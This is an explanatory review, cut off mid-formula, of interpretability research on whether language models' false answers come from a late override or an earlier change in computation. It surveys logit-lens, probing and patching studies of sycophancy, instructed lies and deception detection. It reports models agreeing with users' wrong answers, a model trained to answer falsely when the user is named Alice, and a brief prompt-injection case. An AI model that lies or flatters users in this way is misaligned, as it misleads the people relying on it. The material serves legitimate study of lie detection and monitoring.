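# Late Override or Deeper Change: Where False Answers Arise in Language Models

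## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time, and they sometimes state things that contradict their other answers. For example, a model may answer "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when told to lie. It may also answer "Sydney" when the user insists that Sydney is the capital. This tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong is called sycophancy. The wrong answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, examine the computation that produced it.

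Four things may have happened inside the model. In a *late override*, the true answer, "Canberra", leads partway through the computation, and the last stages then replace it with "Sydney". In a *changed computation*, "Sydney" forms before the last stages and "Canberra" never leads at the point where the model picks its answer, although the model still stores the fact. The instruction to lie, or the user's insistence, has changed the computation much earlier than in a late override.

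The other two possibilities arise mainly when someone has trained a model to say false things. A *changed belief* means that the model no longer represents the true answer in any context, so its answer "Sydney" is sincere. The model in the example has not reached that state, since it still answers "Canberra" to the plain question. A *conditioned response* is a trained link from an input to a false output, with no internal sign that the output is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention a model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think the model is more likely to be producing a trained reaction than trying to make Alice believe anything, and they compare it to an opossum playing dead.

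Some cases fall between a lie and a changed belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept up the new identity so persistently that they interpreted the result as a real change of belief. If so, the change lasted only while the prompt was in place, which is too temporary to count as a changed belief in the strict sense, but it is not obviously a lie either.

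The distinction matters for detecting or preventing false answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses the Sydney case to contrast "blind agreement", where the model does not distinguish correct from incorrect beliefs, with an error that the model registers and then overrides. Blind agreement is a failure of competence, and fixing it requires better training. If the model registers the error, it already contains a signal that a monitor could read or an intervention could use.

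The same reasoning extends to all four possibilities. Under a late override, a monitor could read the true answer in the middle of the computation, and a repair might need to change only the end. Under a changed computation, the monitor would have to look for the knowledge somewhere other than the leading answer, and a repair at the end would probably come too late. If the belief itself has changed, a lie detector has nothing to find, so someone has to check the statement against outside evidence. With a conditioned response, the best approach may be to recognise the trigger. These conclusions follow from the definitions, but experiments have to test whether real models fall neatly into the four classes.

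### How a transformer builds an answer

Most current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists how they process text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines these vectors in a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position.

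Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for its own position and every earlier one, then copies in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as transforming information and often retrieving stored facts.

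Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. For one token position, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives the rule for layer $l$ as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix $U$, the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position, but the reply begins from only one of them: the last token before it, known as the answer position. There the first token of either "Canberra" or "Sydney" has to come out on top.

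Since layers only add to the residual stream, a late override must be an addition, with some late component writing a vector that raises the score of "Sydney" above that of "Canberra". Facts move between positions through attention, so in a changed computation the model might hold the right city in the residual stream at the word "Australia" but never move it to the answer position.

### Tools for looking inside

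Some techniques only read the model's internal state, while others alter it and measure the effect on the output. The *logit lens*, which only reads the state, applies the output step to an intermediate layer, computing $U h_l$ in place of the final scores. This gives the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In a late override, "Canberra" should be the top prediction at some middle layer.

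The lens can misread a layer whose activations are not yet in the format that the output step requires. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned transformation at each layer. But its training pulls every layer's reading towards the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that this can obscure intermediate steps. That is a serious drawback when looking for a true answer that later disappears.

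A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. They run the model on statements already labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information correlated with truth, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property.

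*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". They then repeat the Colosseum run with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the change. To study a lie, a researcher can copy states from an honest run into a lying one, layer by layer, and see which layers restore the correct answer, "Canberra".

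*Ablation* removes a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero, to see what changes. *Can LLMs Lie?* uses it to search for components whose removal reliably prevents lies. *Steering* pushes the activations, while the model runs, along a direction that researchers associate with some behaviour. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports an early success by Li and colleagues, who kept activations associated with truthful answers high. This raised the accuracy of a LLaMA-based model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 36% to 65%.

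Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* addresses this problem with a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Many of these entries match something a person can name, and the method needs no labels.

### Three meanings of "deep"

The word "deep" is confusing in this literature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, conclude that sycophancy comes from an override of learned knowledge "in deeper layers", meaning the last ones. Many papers count depth this way, from input to output. In ordinary speech, however, a deep change goes to the root, and the root of an answer lies in the earlier layers. In this sense, a deep change to an answer begins earlier in the computation, and a late override is shallow even though it takes place in what many papers call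 the deepest layers.

The term "override" needs the same care. Wang and colleagues report that, once a user has stated a wrong opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Despite the paper's title, this finding fits a changed computation better than a late override.

Depth can also mean how far into the reply a behaviour reaches, measured in tokens. In this sense, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety training shallow when it mostly alters the first few tokens of the output, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models that way. A behaviour's depth in tokens does not indicate the layer in which it begins.

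Depth of belief is how widely a false claim carries over to other questions and how well it holds up when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implant false facts in models, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and measure three things. The first is generality, for example whether the model uses 450 °F when it writes code for a smart oven, or lets it affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, which they test by telling the model that its training contained something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is how closely the model's activations for the claim resemble those for genuine knowledge.

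Belief in this sense comes in degrees. One of their models used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when they asked it to criticise a text. A changed belief is the extreme case, in which no trace of the truth remains in any context. Depth of belief is also distinct from depth in layers, since a user's insistence might redirect the computation from an early layer onwards without affecting the next conversation.

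### What counts as a lie

Most papers on lie detection define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts this definition and notes that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. It gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim (changed belief) or have learned to produce the words as a reflex (conditioned response).

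Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the word "deception" and speak of knowing falsehoods. A reply contains one if it asserts some statement that the model, given everything earlier in the conversation, believes to be false. Oddly, the statement may then be true in fact, provided the model believes it is not. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

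- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has used.
- The model says it with high probability once the researcher removes the pressure to say the opposite and changes as little else as possible.
- The model did well in training on material that it could not have learned without taking the fact to be true.

The Canberra case passes the second test because the model answers "Canberra" again when the instruction to lie is removed. Verifying belief is often much harder.

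Cooney and colleagues also require the model to know, in the context where it lies, that it is lying, a condition that some earlier work leaves out. A belief that shows up only in another conversation is not enough. This matters most for a changed computation. Suppose a model holds the fact about Canberra, but there is no sign of the error in its activations while it agrees with the user. It has lied under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

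A late override or a changed computation can involve a lie in a thin sense that leaves open whether the model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. A model that says "Sydney" because the user told it to lie may not be trying to deceive anyone. Pandey likewise uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about intent.

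### Where the question came from

Two lines of work led to the question. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a post called *interpreting GPT* and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2. The readings often went from nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers to a good guess well before the end. In one exception, the model correctly predicted that the word "plasma" would recur in a passage, but the word appeared in the readings only in the very last layers. Information can evidently be present for many layers before the lens picks it up, and nostalgebraist cautioned that the method shows only some of what the model is doing.

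The second line of research looked for truth in a model's activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's knowledge separately from its outputs. Their probe needs no labels because it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. When they added wrongly answered questions to the prompts for a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed high, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

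In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a labelled probe on two models of 32 layers each. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they read five layers, from the 16th to the last, and always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) offered evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, as a direction in activation space.

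Halawi and colleagues connected the two lines of research by finding that models shown wrongly labelled examples compute the correct answer in intermediate layers before later layers copy the wrong label. Wang and colleagues, and then Pandey, studied the same question in models under pressure from a user.

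## What each account predicts, in a worked example

A toy model with invented numbers shows what each account predicts and which experiments can distinguish the accounts. It tracks the margin at the answer position, which is the true answer's score minus the false one's. In the running example, this is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney", so a positive margin means that "Canberra" has the higher logit. The toy model ignores every other word.

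It also groups the layers into an early, a middle and a late block, each of which adds a number to the margin:

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| Late override | 0 | +4 | −7 | −3 |
| Changed computation | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

In the honest run, the model answers a plain question. In the other two runs, someone has told it to lie. The late-override run matches the honest run until the late block, while the changed-computation run departs from it in the middle block.

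The numbers can be added because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the margin is almost a linear function of that stream. It is not exactly linear because most models apply a rescaling step just before the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale constant, which makes each layer's direct effect on the logits exactly additive. The toy example leaves out the rescaling.

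Probabilities do not add up in this way. With only two possible answers, a margin of $M$ gives the true answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-M})$, which is 99.3% for the honest run, 4.7% for the late override and 1.8% for the changed computation. Adding 2 to a margin of −1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%, but adding 2 to a margin of +5 raises it by less than one percentage point. For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure logit differences. A plot of probabilities can make a modest contribution look decisive because it moved the margin past zero.

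### What the logit lens returns

The logit lens, applied after each block, gives the running total: 0, +4, +5 in the honest run; 0, +4, −3 in the late override; and 0, −3, −4 in the changed computation. Only the reading after the middle block distinguishes the two kinds of lie, with +4 for the override and −3 for the changed computation. The final reading just repeats the model's answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the final-layer reading matched the output more than 99% of the time, and calls this a tautology.

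Even if the reading after the early block is 0, the instruction to lie may already have reached the answer position in a form that favours neither city. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's opinion similarly arrives several layers before the lens shows any effect.

A reading of +4 followed by a false answer also does not prove that the model lied, because an honest mistake can involve the same late override. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 paper on character counting, describes correct answers that form early in the model's computation and are suppressed later, in a task where nobody has asked the model to deceive.

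### Swaps with opposite outcomes

Suppose a researcher takes a lying run and replaces only the late block's contribution with the +1 from the honest run. Under the late-override account, the total becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = +5, and the model answers "Canberra" again. Under the changed-computation account, the total becomes 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, and the model still answers "Sydney".

Suppose the researcher instead replaces the state after the middle block with the one from the honest run, whose running total is +4, and keeps the late contribution from the lying run. The late override account predicts a total of 4 − 7 = −3, so the answer is still false, while the changed computation account predicts 4 − 1 = +3, so the answer is true.

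Each swap therefore corrects one kind of lie but not the other. Running both also guards against a false positive that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. An intervention that damages the model tends to pull the margin towards zero, and when the margin starts at −3, this looks like progress towards the truth. General damage would be unlikely to make one swap correct the answer while the other had no effect.

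Researchers often report such results as the fraction of the gap that a swap closes:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{lie}}}{M_{\text{honest}} - M_{\text{lie}}}$$

If the false answer comes from a late override, replacing the late contribution closes the whole gap and replacing the middle state closes none of it. If it comes from a changed computation, replacing the late contribution closes 2/9 of the gap (22%) and replacing the middle state closes 7/9 (78%). The two fractions add up to 1 because the toy model's blocks act independently. In a real model, a sum far from 1 would indicate that the blocks interact.

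The middle swap works only if the late contribution stays fixed. Ordinary activation patching does not ensure this, because the later layers recompute their outputs from the patched state. In the late-override case, the copied state comes from a run without any instruction to lie, so it may lack whatever signal triggered the late block's −7. The late block might then add +1, for a total of +5, and the override would look just like a changed computation.

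Alternatively, the late block might read the instruction again from other positions and add −7 as before. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions to avoid something, found that patches at one position had no effect up to layer 17, because later layers could still read the instruction elsewhere. Ordinary patching can also miss an override. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that patching the whole state in a version of Llama 3.1 could not reveal a suppression at layer 24 that other experiments in the paper had found.

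A technique called path patching solves this problem by sending a changed activation along chosen routes only. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to separate a component's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other components. For example, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) changes what the MLP in layer 10 sends directly to the output, while layer 11 still receives the original activation. The toy's middle swap does the same with a whole block.

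### Two tests that separate nothing

Some experiments give the same result under both accounts, such as copying the honest run's whole state at the answer position after the last layer into the other run. The output step uses only that state, so the margin becomes +5 whatever happened earlier. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes patching the residual stream after a certain layer as equivalent to hard-coding the other run's output.

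Even well before the last layer, a successful patch may not show where a false answer arose, because a late state copied from an honest run already contains the results of that run's earlier layers. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under pressure from other models' wrong answers, and found that copying the state at any layer from 18 onwards restored 96.8% of the lost probability. The start of their curve is more informative, since patches at layers 10 to 12 did nothing and recovery began at layer 14. In their work on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues patched the same Llama model at layer 32, its last. That patch can confirm that the final states carry different answers, but it cannot show where the difference arose.

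The other uninformative test is a probe trained to predict the model's output. After the late block, the margin is negative in both lying runs, so the probe can predict "Sydney" in both. It may also succeed in earlier layers by detecting the instruction to lie. In either case, its success doesn't depend on whether "Canberra" ever led. Chen and colleagues found that certain late attention heads encode the correct answer in plain runs and the user's wrong answer in sycophantic ones, so a probe on those heads would follow the output.

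Labelling the training data by truth does not necessarily avoid the problem. If every training example comes from an honest run, the true answer and the model's output are the same, and the probe may learn either. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe on runs without pressure, using questions the model answered correctly. In the last layer, its accuracy was 88.5% in a condition where the model gave in to pressure on about 10% of questions, and 0.5% in one where it gave in on nearly all of them. The probe evidently tracked the answer the model was about to give. To test whether the model still represents the true answer, a researcher needs examples in which truth and output differ. The toy example also leaves out the fact that a probe can draw on parts of the activation that have no effect on the margin.

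### Where changed belief fits

Suppose training has changed a model's belief about Australia's capital. The model's three blocks might contribute 0, −3 and −1 to the margin, the same as in the changed computation. The logit lens would then give the same readings in both cases, and the margin at the answer position would not distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie.

The swaps do not help much either, because this model has no honest run to copy a state from. Its margin is still −4 when it is asked the plain question. A researcher could copy a state from the model before the training, and the margint might turn positive. But that would show only that the earlier model represented the answer, which leaves open whether the trained model still does.

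Blocking attention to the instruction to lie distinguishes the two cases. Under a changed computation, the middle block should return to +4 and the final margin to +5. Under a changed belief, the margin stays at −4. Deleting the instruction from the prompt is a simpler version of the test, but blocking attention lets the researcher choose the layers. *Can LLMs Lie?* disrupted lies this way by blocking attention to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12.

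A negative result from this test can mislead, because the instruction can affect the answer indirectly. *Can LLMs Lie?* found that in the Llama model it examined, information about the instruction passed first to the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, and then to the answer position. If a researcher blocks only the direct route from the word "lie" to the answer position, the model might still lie, and the researcher could mistake a changed computation for a changed belief.

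Blocking attention to the instruction also restores the true answer in a late override, so this test cannot replace the two swaps. It cannot identify a conditioned response either. In the model triggered by the name Alice, blocking attention to the name should bring back the right answers whether or not the model represents the wrong ones as false.

### Late layers that respond

The toy example's main simplification is that each block contributes a fixed number whatever the other blocks do. In a real model, what late layers contribute depends on what earlier layers write, and late layers can compensate when earlier ones are damaged. McGrath and colleagues showed this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and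 measured how later layers changed.

The later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's logit also reduced it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

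The toy can include this response if the late contribution $L$ depends on the middle contribution $m$:

$$L = c - 0.7m$$

where $c$ stands for everything else that affects the late block. In the honest run $m$ is 4 and $L$ is +1, so $c$ must be 3.8. If a researcher now removes the middle block's contribution, the late block rises from +1 to +3.8. The final margin falls only from +5 to +3.8, although the middle block had supplied 4 of the original 5 points. Judged by this ablation alone, the middle block would seem to matter little.

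Experiments support a straight-line response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, and they varied the strength of the signal there in steps. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion, and 52 of those pushed against it. They conclude that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model, so an ablation releases it rather than activating a backup component. This fits the toy example, where the honest run's late contribution of +1 consists of +3.8 and a standing opposition of −2.8. Release may not be the full explanation, since *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in the small model Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed attention heads one at a time,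 the suppression faded and the contribution of backup heads grew.

A model can push against the true answer in its late layers without lying. *Interpretability in the Wild* found two attention heads in GPT-2 that did this on a task involving no deception, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads consistently lowered the score of the correct name, possibly because this limits the loss from confident mistakes.

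The response of later layers also makes it harder to choose where to divide the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without intervention. A true answer that leads at only one layer may lose its lead through this routine correction, so a lead that lasts several layers is better evidence of an override.

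Compensation can even undo the toy's most useful result. In the changed computation, $m$ is −3 and $L$ is −1, so $c$ is −3.1. If the researcher copies in the honest middle state, raising $m$ to 4, and lets the late block respond, the late contribution drops to −5.9. The final margin is then −1.9 and the model still answers "Sydney", whereas the same swap gave +3 when the late contribution was fixed. The late override stays at −3 because its middle block was already at +4, so the swap fails under both accounts. Fixing the late contribution restores the contrast, but the result then measures only the middle state's direct effect on the output, not the answer the model would have given if its late layers could respond.

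## Reading the model's prediction layer by layer

Researchers using the logit lens first found something close to a late override in models that were imitating mistakes, not lying.

### Copying wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, asked language models to classify short texts, for example by sentiment or topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, followed by the text to classify. The researchers either labeled every example correctly or swapped the labels consistently, so that, for example, every positive review was labeled "negative". They used 14 datasets and 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

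GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. On tasks with more than two classes, 40 wrong examples doubled the rate at which GPT-J chose the particular wrong label that matched the swap, so the examples did more than confuse it.

Halawi and colleagues then read each model's prediction after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. It diverged at what they call a critical layer, which in GPT-J fell between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and declined with wrong ones. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16, by removing everything that later layers add, raised its accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads worked almost as well (47.6%), while removing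 only the late MLPs hardly helped (38.0%). Stopping early raised accuracy by only 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX.

The importance of attention suggested that some late heads were copying labels from the examples. In a toy task, the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the model has to label "beet". Certain heads attend to the word "sport" after the other vegetables and raise its score. Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, and used the toy task to identify five of them in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. On average, these five raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct one's, while random heads showed no such difference. Setting the five heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads had little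 effect.

These figures only partly support a late override. When GPT-J stopped after layer 16, it scored 64.0% with correct examples and 47.7% with wrong ones, so more than half of the final 28-point gap was present before the later layers. The accuracy measure also has a limitation. To correct for a model's general preference for one label, it counts a two-class answer as right if the true label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset, even if the false label is more probable. The scores therefore don't show how often the true label was more probable at an earlier layer and then fell behind.

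Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the model merely adopts a new vocabulary, in which "negative" means positive, which would leave the late layers no true answer to displace. Using film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Given wrong examples, the intermediate readings beat chance with the real words but not with the letters, so the meaning of the labels evidently mattered. A preliminary test also found the pattern in a case closer to an instructed lie, prompt injection, where text in the prompt tells the model to ignore its task and do something else.

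### A user who states a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues studied a more everyday form of pressure. They gave four-option questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, to seven models of similar size, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon, OPT, OLMoE and Pythia families. In the main condition, the user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong option, saying something like "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user on 63.7% of questions on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion led a model away from an answer it knew.

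The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Agreement differed by less than five points between self-described beginners and experts in six of the models, and by about seven in Pythia. Grammatical person mattered more. Agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the opinion was attributed to the user ("I believe") than when it was attributed to someone else ("they believe").

To find out when the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the four answer letters. At each layer they gave every option $x$ a Decision Score:

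$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the option's logit, $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The leading option always scores 1 and the last one 0. Logits of 12, 11, 9 and 8 give scores of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and so do logits of 2.04, 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00. The measure therefore shows the order and relative spacing of the options, but not how strongly the model prefers one.

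In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in layers 1 to 10, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The predictions diverged at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer took the lead in prompts without an opinion and the user's answer took the lead in prompts with one. With an opinion, the user's answer was dominant from about layer 19. The Qwen model showed a similar shift at layer 22 of 28.

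Like the lack of a strong preference for the correct answer, the timing points to a changed computation. Even in the plain run, a preference for the correct answer develops only in the layers where the runs split. The user's opinion therefore takes effect while the answer is forming, before the correct answer has a lead that later layers could override. However, the curves are averages over many questions, and they could look much the same if the correct answer led briefly on a fifth of the questions and the user's answer led throughout on the rest. Ruling out a minority of late overrides would require counting the questions on which the correct answer led and then lost.

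Wang and colleagues also describe a second stage, in which the opinion changes the model's internal representations more deeply. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P$ comes from the plain run and $Q$ from the run with an opinion. The divergence between them is negligible in the early and middle layers and rises sharply only near the end. For the Llama model, the paper puts the peak at around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another.

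Both distributions are logit-lens readings, so the divergence measures a change in the predicted words, not in the whole internal state. An opinion could alter the activations much earlier in ways that the output step does not pick up. The delay between the two stages could also come from how the two measures are calculated. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the opinion turns a margin of +0.1 into −0.1. The Decision Scores swap completely, but the KL divergence is only 0.005. If later layers then widen the margins to +5 and −5, the Decision Scores stay the same while the divergence grows to about 4.9. A single change that later layers amplify would therefore look like two stages. In the Qwen models, the two distributions become similar again in the final layer, which is also hard to reconcile with a lasting change in representation.

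Wang and colleagues' patching experiment does not show whether false answers come from a late override or a deeper change. They patched the layer where the divergence peaked, which they took to be layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Copying the plain run's state into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement in plain runs to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last, and a swap there would change the answer under either explanation. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched earlier layers of the same model and found that recovery began at layer 14. This is better evidence of a change around the middle of the network, although the pressure in their experiment came from other models.

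The explanation of why the user's expertise had no effect has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that the model's states at layer 32, the last layer, were nearly the same for beginners, intermediates and experts, and concluded that the model does not encode expertise internally. But the state at the last layer mostly reflects the coming answer, and the answers barely differed. The states would therefore be similar even if earlier layers had encoded the user's expertise and the model had not used it.

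### Late reversals without deception

Late reversals also occur without lies or misleading prompts. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most of their datasets even when the examples were labelled correctly.

Letter counting provides a second case. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on how often a letter occurs in a word. On 10,000 prompts with a correct answer of one, two or three, most of the models did little better than guessing. Yet probes at the word's last token could read the correct count with over 80% accuracy from most layers. The late layers then pushed the models towards a default answer. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", and most of the suppression came from its last two layers. By the study's measure, the final attention heads contributed about 9 percentage points, the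 final MLP 8 and the MLP before it 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, at 7.5 points.

The term "suppression" is somewhat stronger than this measure can support. The measure is the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one, so it rises whenever the wrong answer gains on the correct one, even if the correct answer never led. The researchers also computed it only on questions the models got wrong, where it has to end up positive. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy fell below 80% at the answer position, which suggests that some of the information never reached that position. For at least some questions, then, the error may resemble a changed computation with a late push toward the wrong answer.

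A clearer late override occurs when a model follows a harmless instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tests Qwen2.5-7B on completing phrases such as "The capital of France is" without using the obvious word. In logit-lens readings, the forbidden word has almost no probability until the last six of the model's 28 layers. On prompts where that word was by far the most likely completion, its probability rose to about 0.93 without the prohibition. With the prohibition, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising to 0.86 when it did not.

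Patching supports the interpretation that this is a late override. Copying the state from a run without the prohibition into runs where the model obeyed it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 or 25, presumably because the remaining layers suppressed the word again. The same swap raised it by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at the last layer. However, the model is following an innocent request here and need not be misleading anyone.

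Late layers can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, examined 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail, such as a negation, that reverses the correct answer. At each layer, Deng computed the margin between the two candidate answers for both prompts, then subtracted one margin from the other to cancel any general preference for one of the words. Somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, the models tended to favour the wrong answer, and later layers corrected it. This could not be seen in the outputs, because accuracy was at least 97% throughout.

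Deng checked the result by copying middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong answer. Another experiment removed everything that the last 15% of layers add, and showed that these layers were correcting particular answers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, overall accuracy on negation fell only from 98% to 95%, but the answer changed on 11% of the items with the strongest mid-layer lean towards the wrong answer and on none of those with the weakest. On a second task, which required the model to track who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

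These findings make it risky to treat an answer's lead in the middle layers as the model's belief. If a lead for the true answer proved that a model knew it was lying, the same rule would imply that Deng's models believed a falsehood but told the truth anyway. It is safer to treat the leading answer as one candidate in an unfinished computation. To show that a model lied, researchers also need to compare its false answers with honest errors on similar questions and show that the late reversal depends on the instruction or the pressure.

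Many ordinary errors don't involve a clear reversal. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) counts how many attention heads in each layer of a 28-layer model favour each option in multiple-choice questions. When the model answered correctly, the right option became the most favoured about 68% of the way through the layers, and by 82% of the way through, 22 of the 28 heads favoured it. When the model answered wrongly, later layers did overwrite some correct choices, but the main sign of an error was that the late heads didn't converge on any option. In the first layer, all 28 heads favoured option A, whatever the correct answer was. Readings of answer letters in early layers, including those of Wang and colleagues, may therefore reflect an option's position more than its content.

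### What the lenses can miss

All these trajectories depend on how well the logit lens reads an unfinished state. The model's real logits can be written in terms of the state after any layer $l$:

$$\text{logits} = U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h_l + \sum_{k>l} F_k\right)$$

Here $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, and "norm" is the rescaling step before the output. The lens sets the sum to zero. But the later layers may add something similar on every input, and the output step may rely on this constant contribution. Leaving it out gives the output step a kind of input it doesn't normally receive.

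*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the last word the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others compared with the final output. This bias was 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A steady rise or fall in a word's lens probability may therefore reflect a change in this bias between layers rather than a change in the model's preference.

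The tuned lens makes two corrections, computing

$$U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

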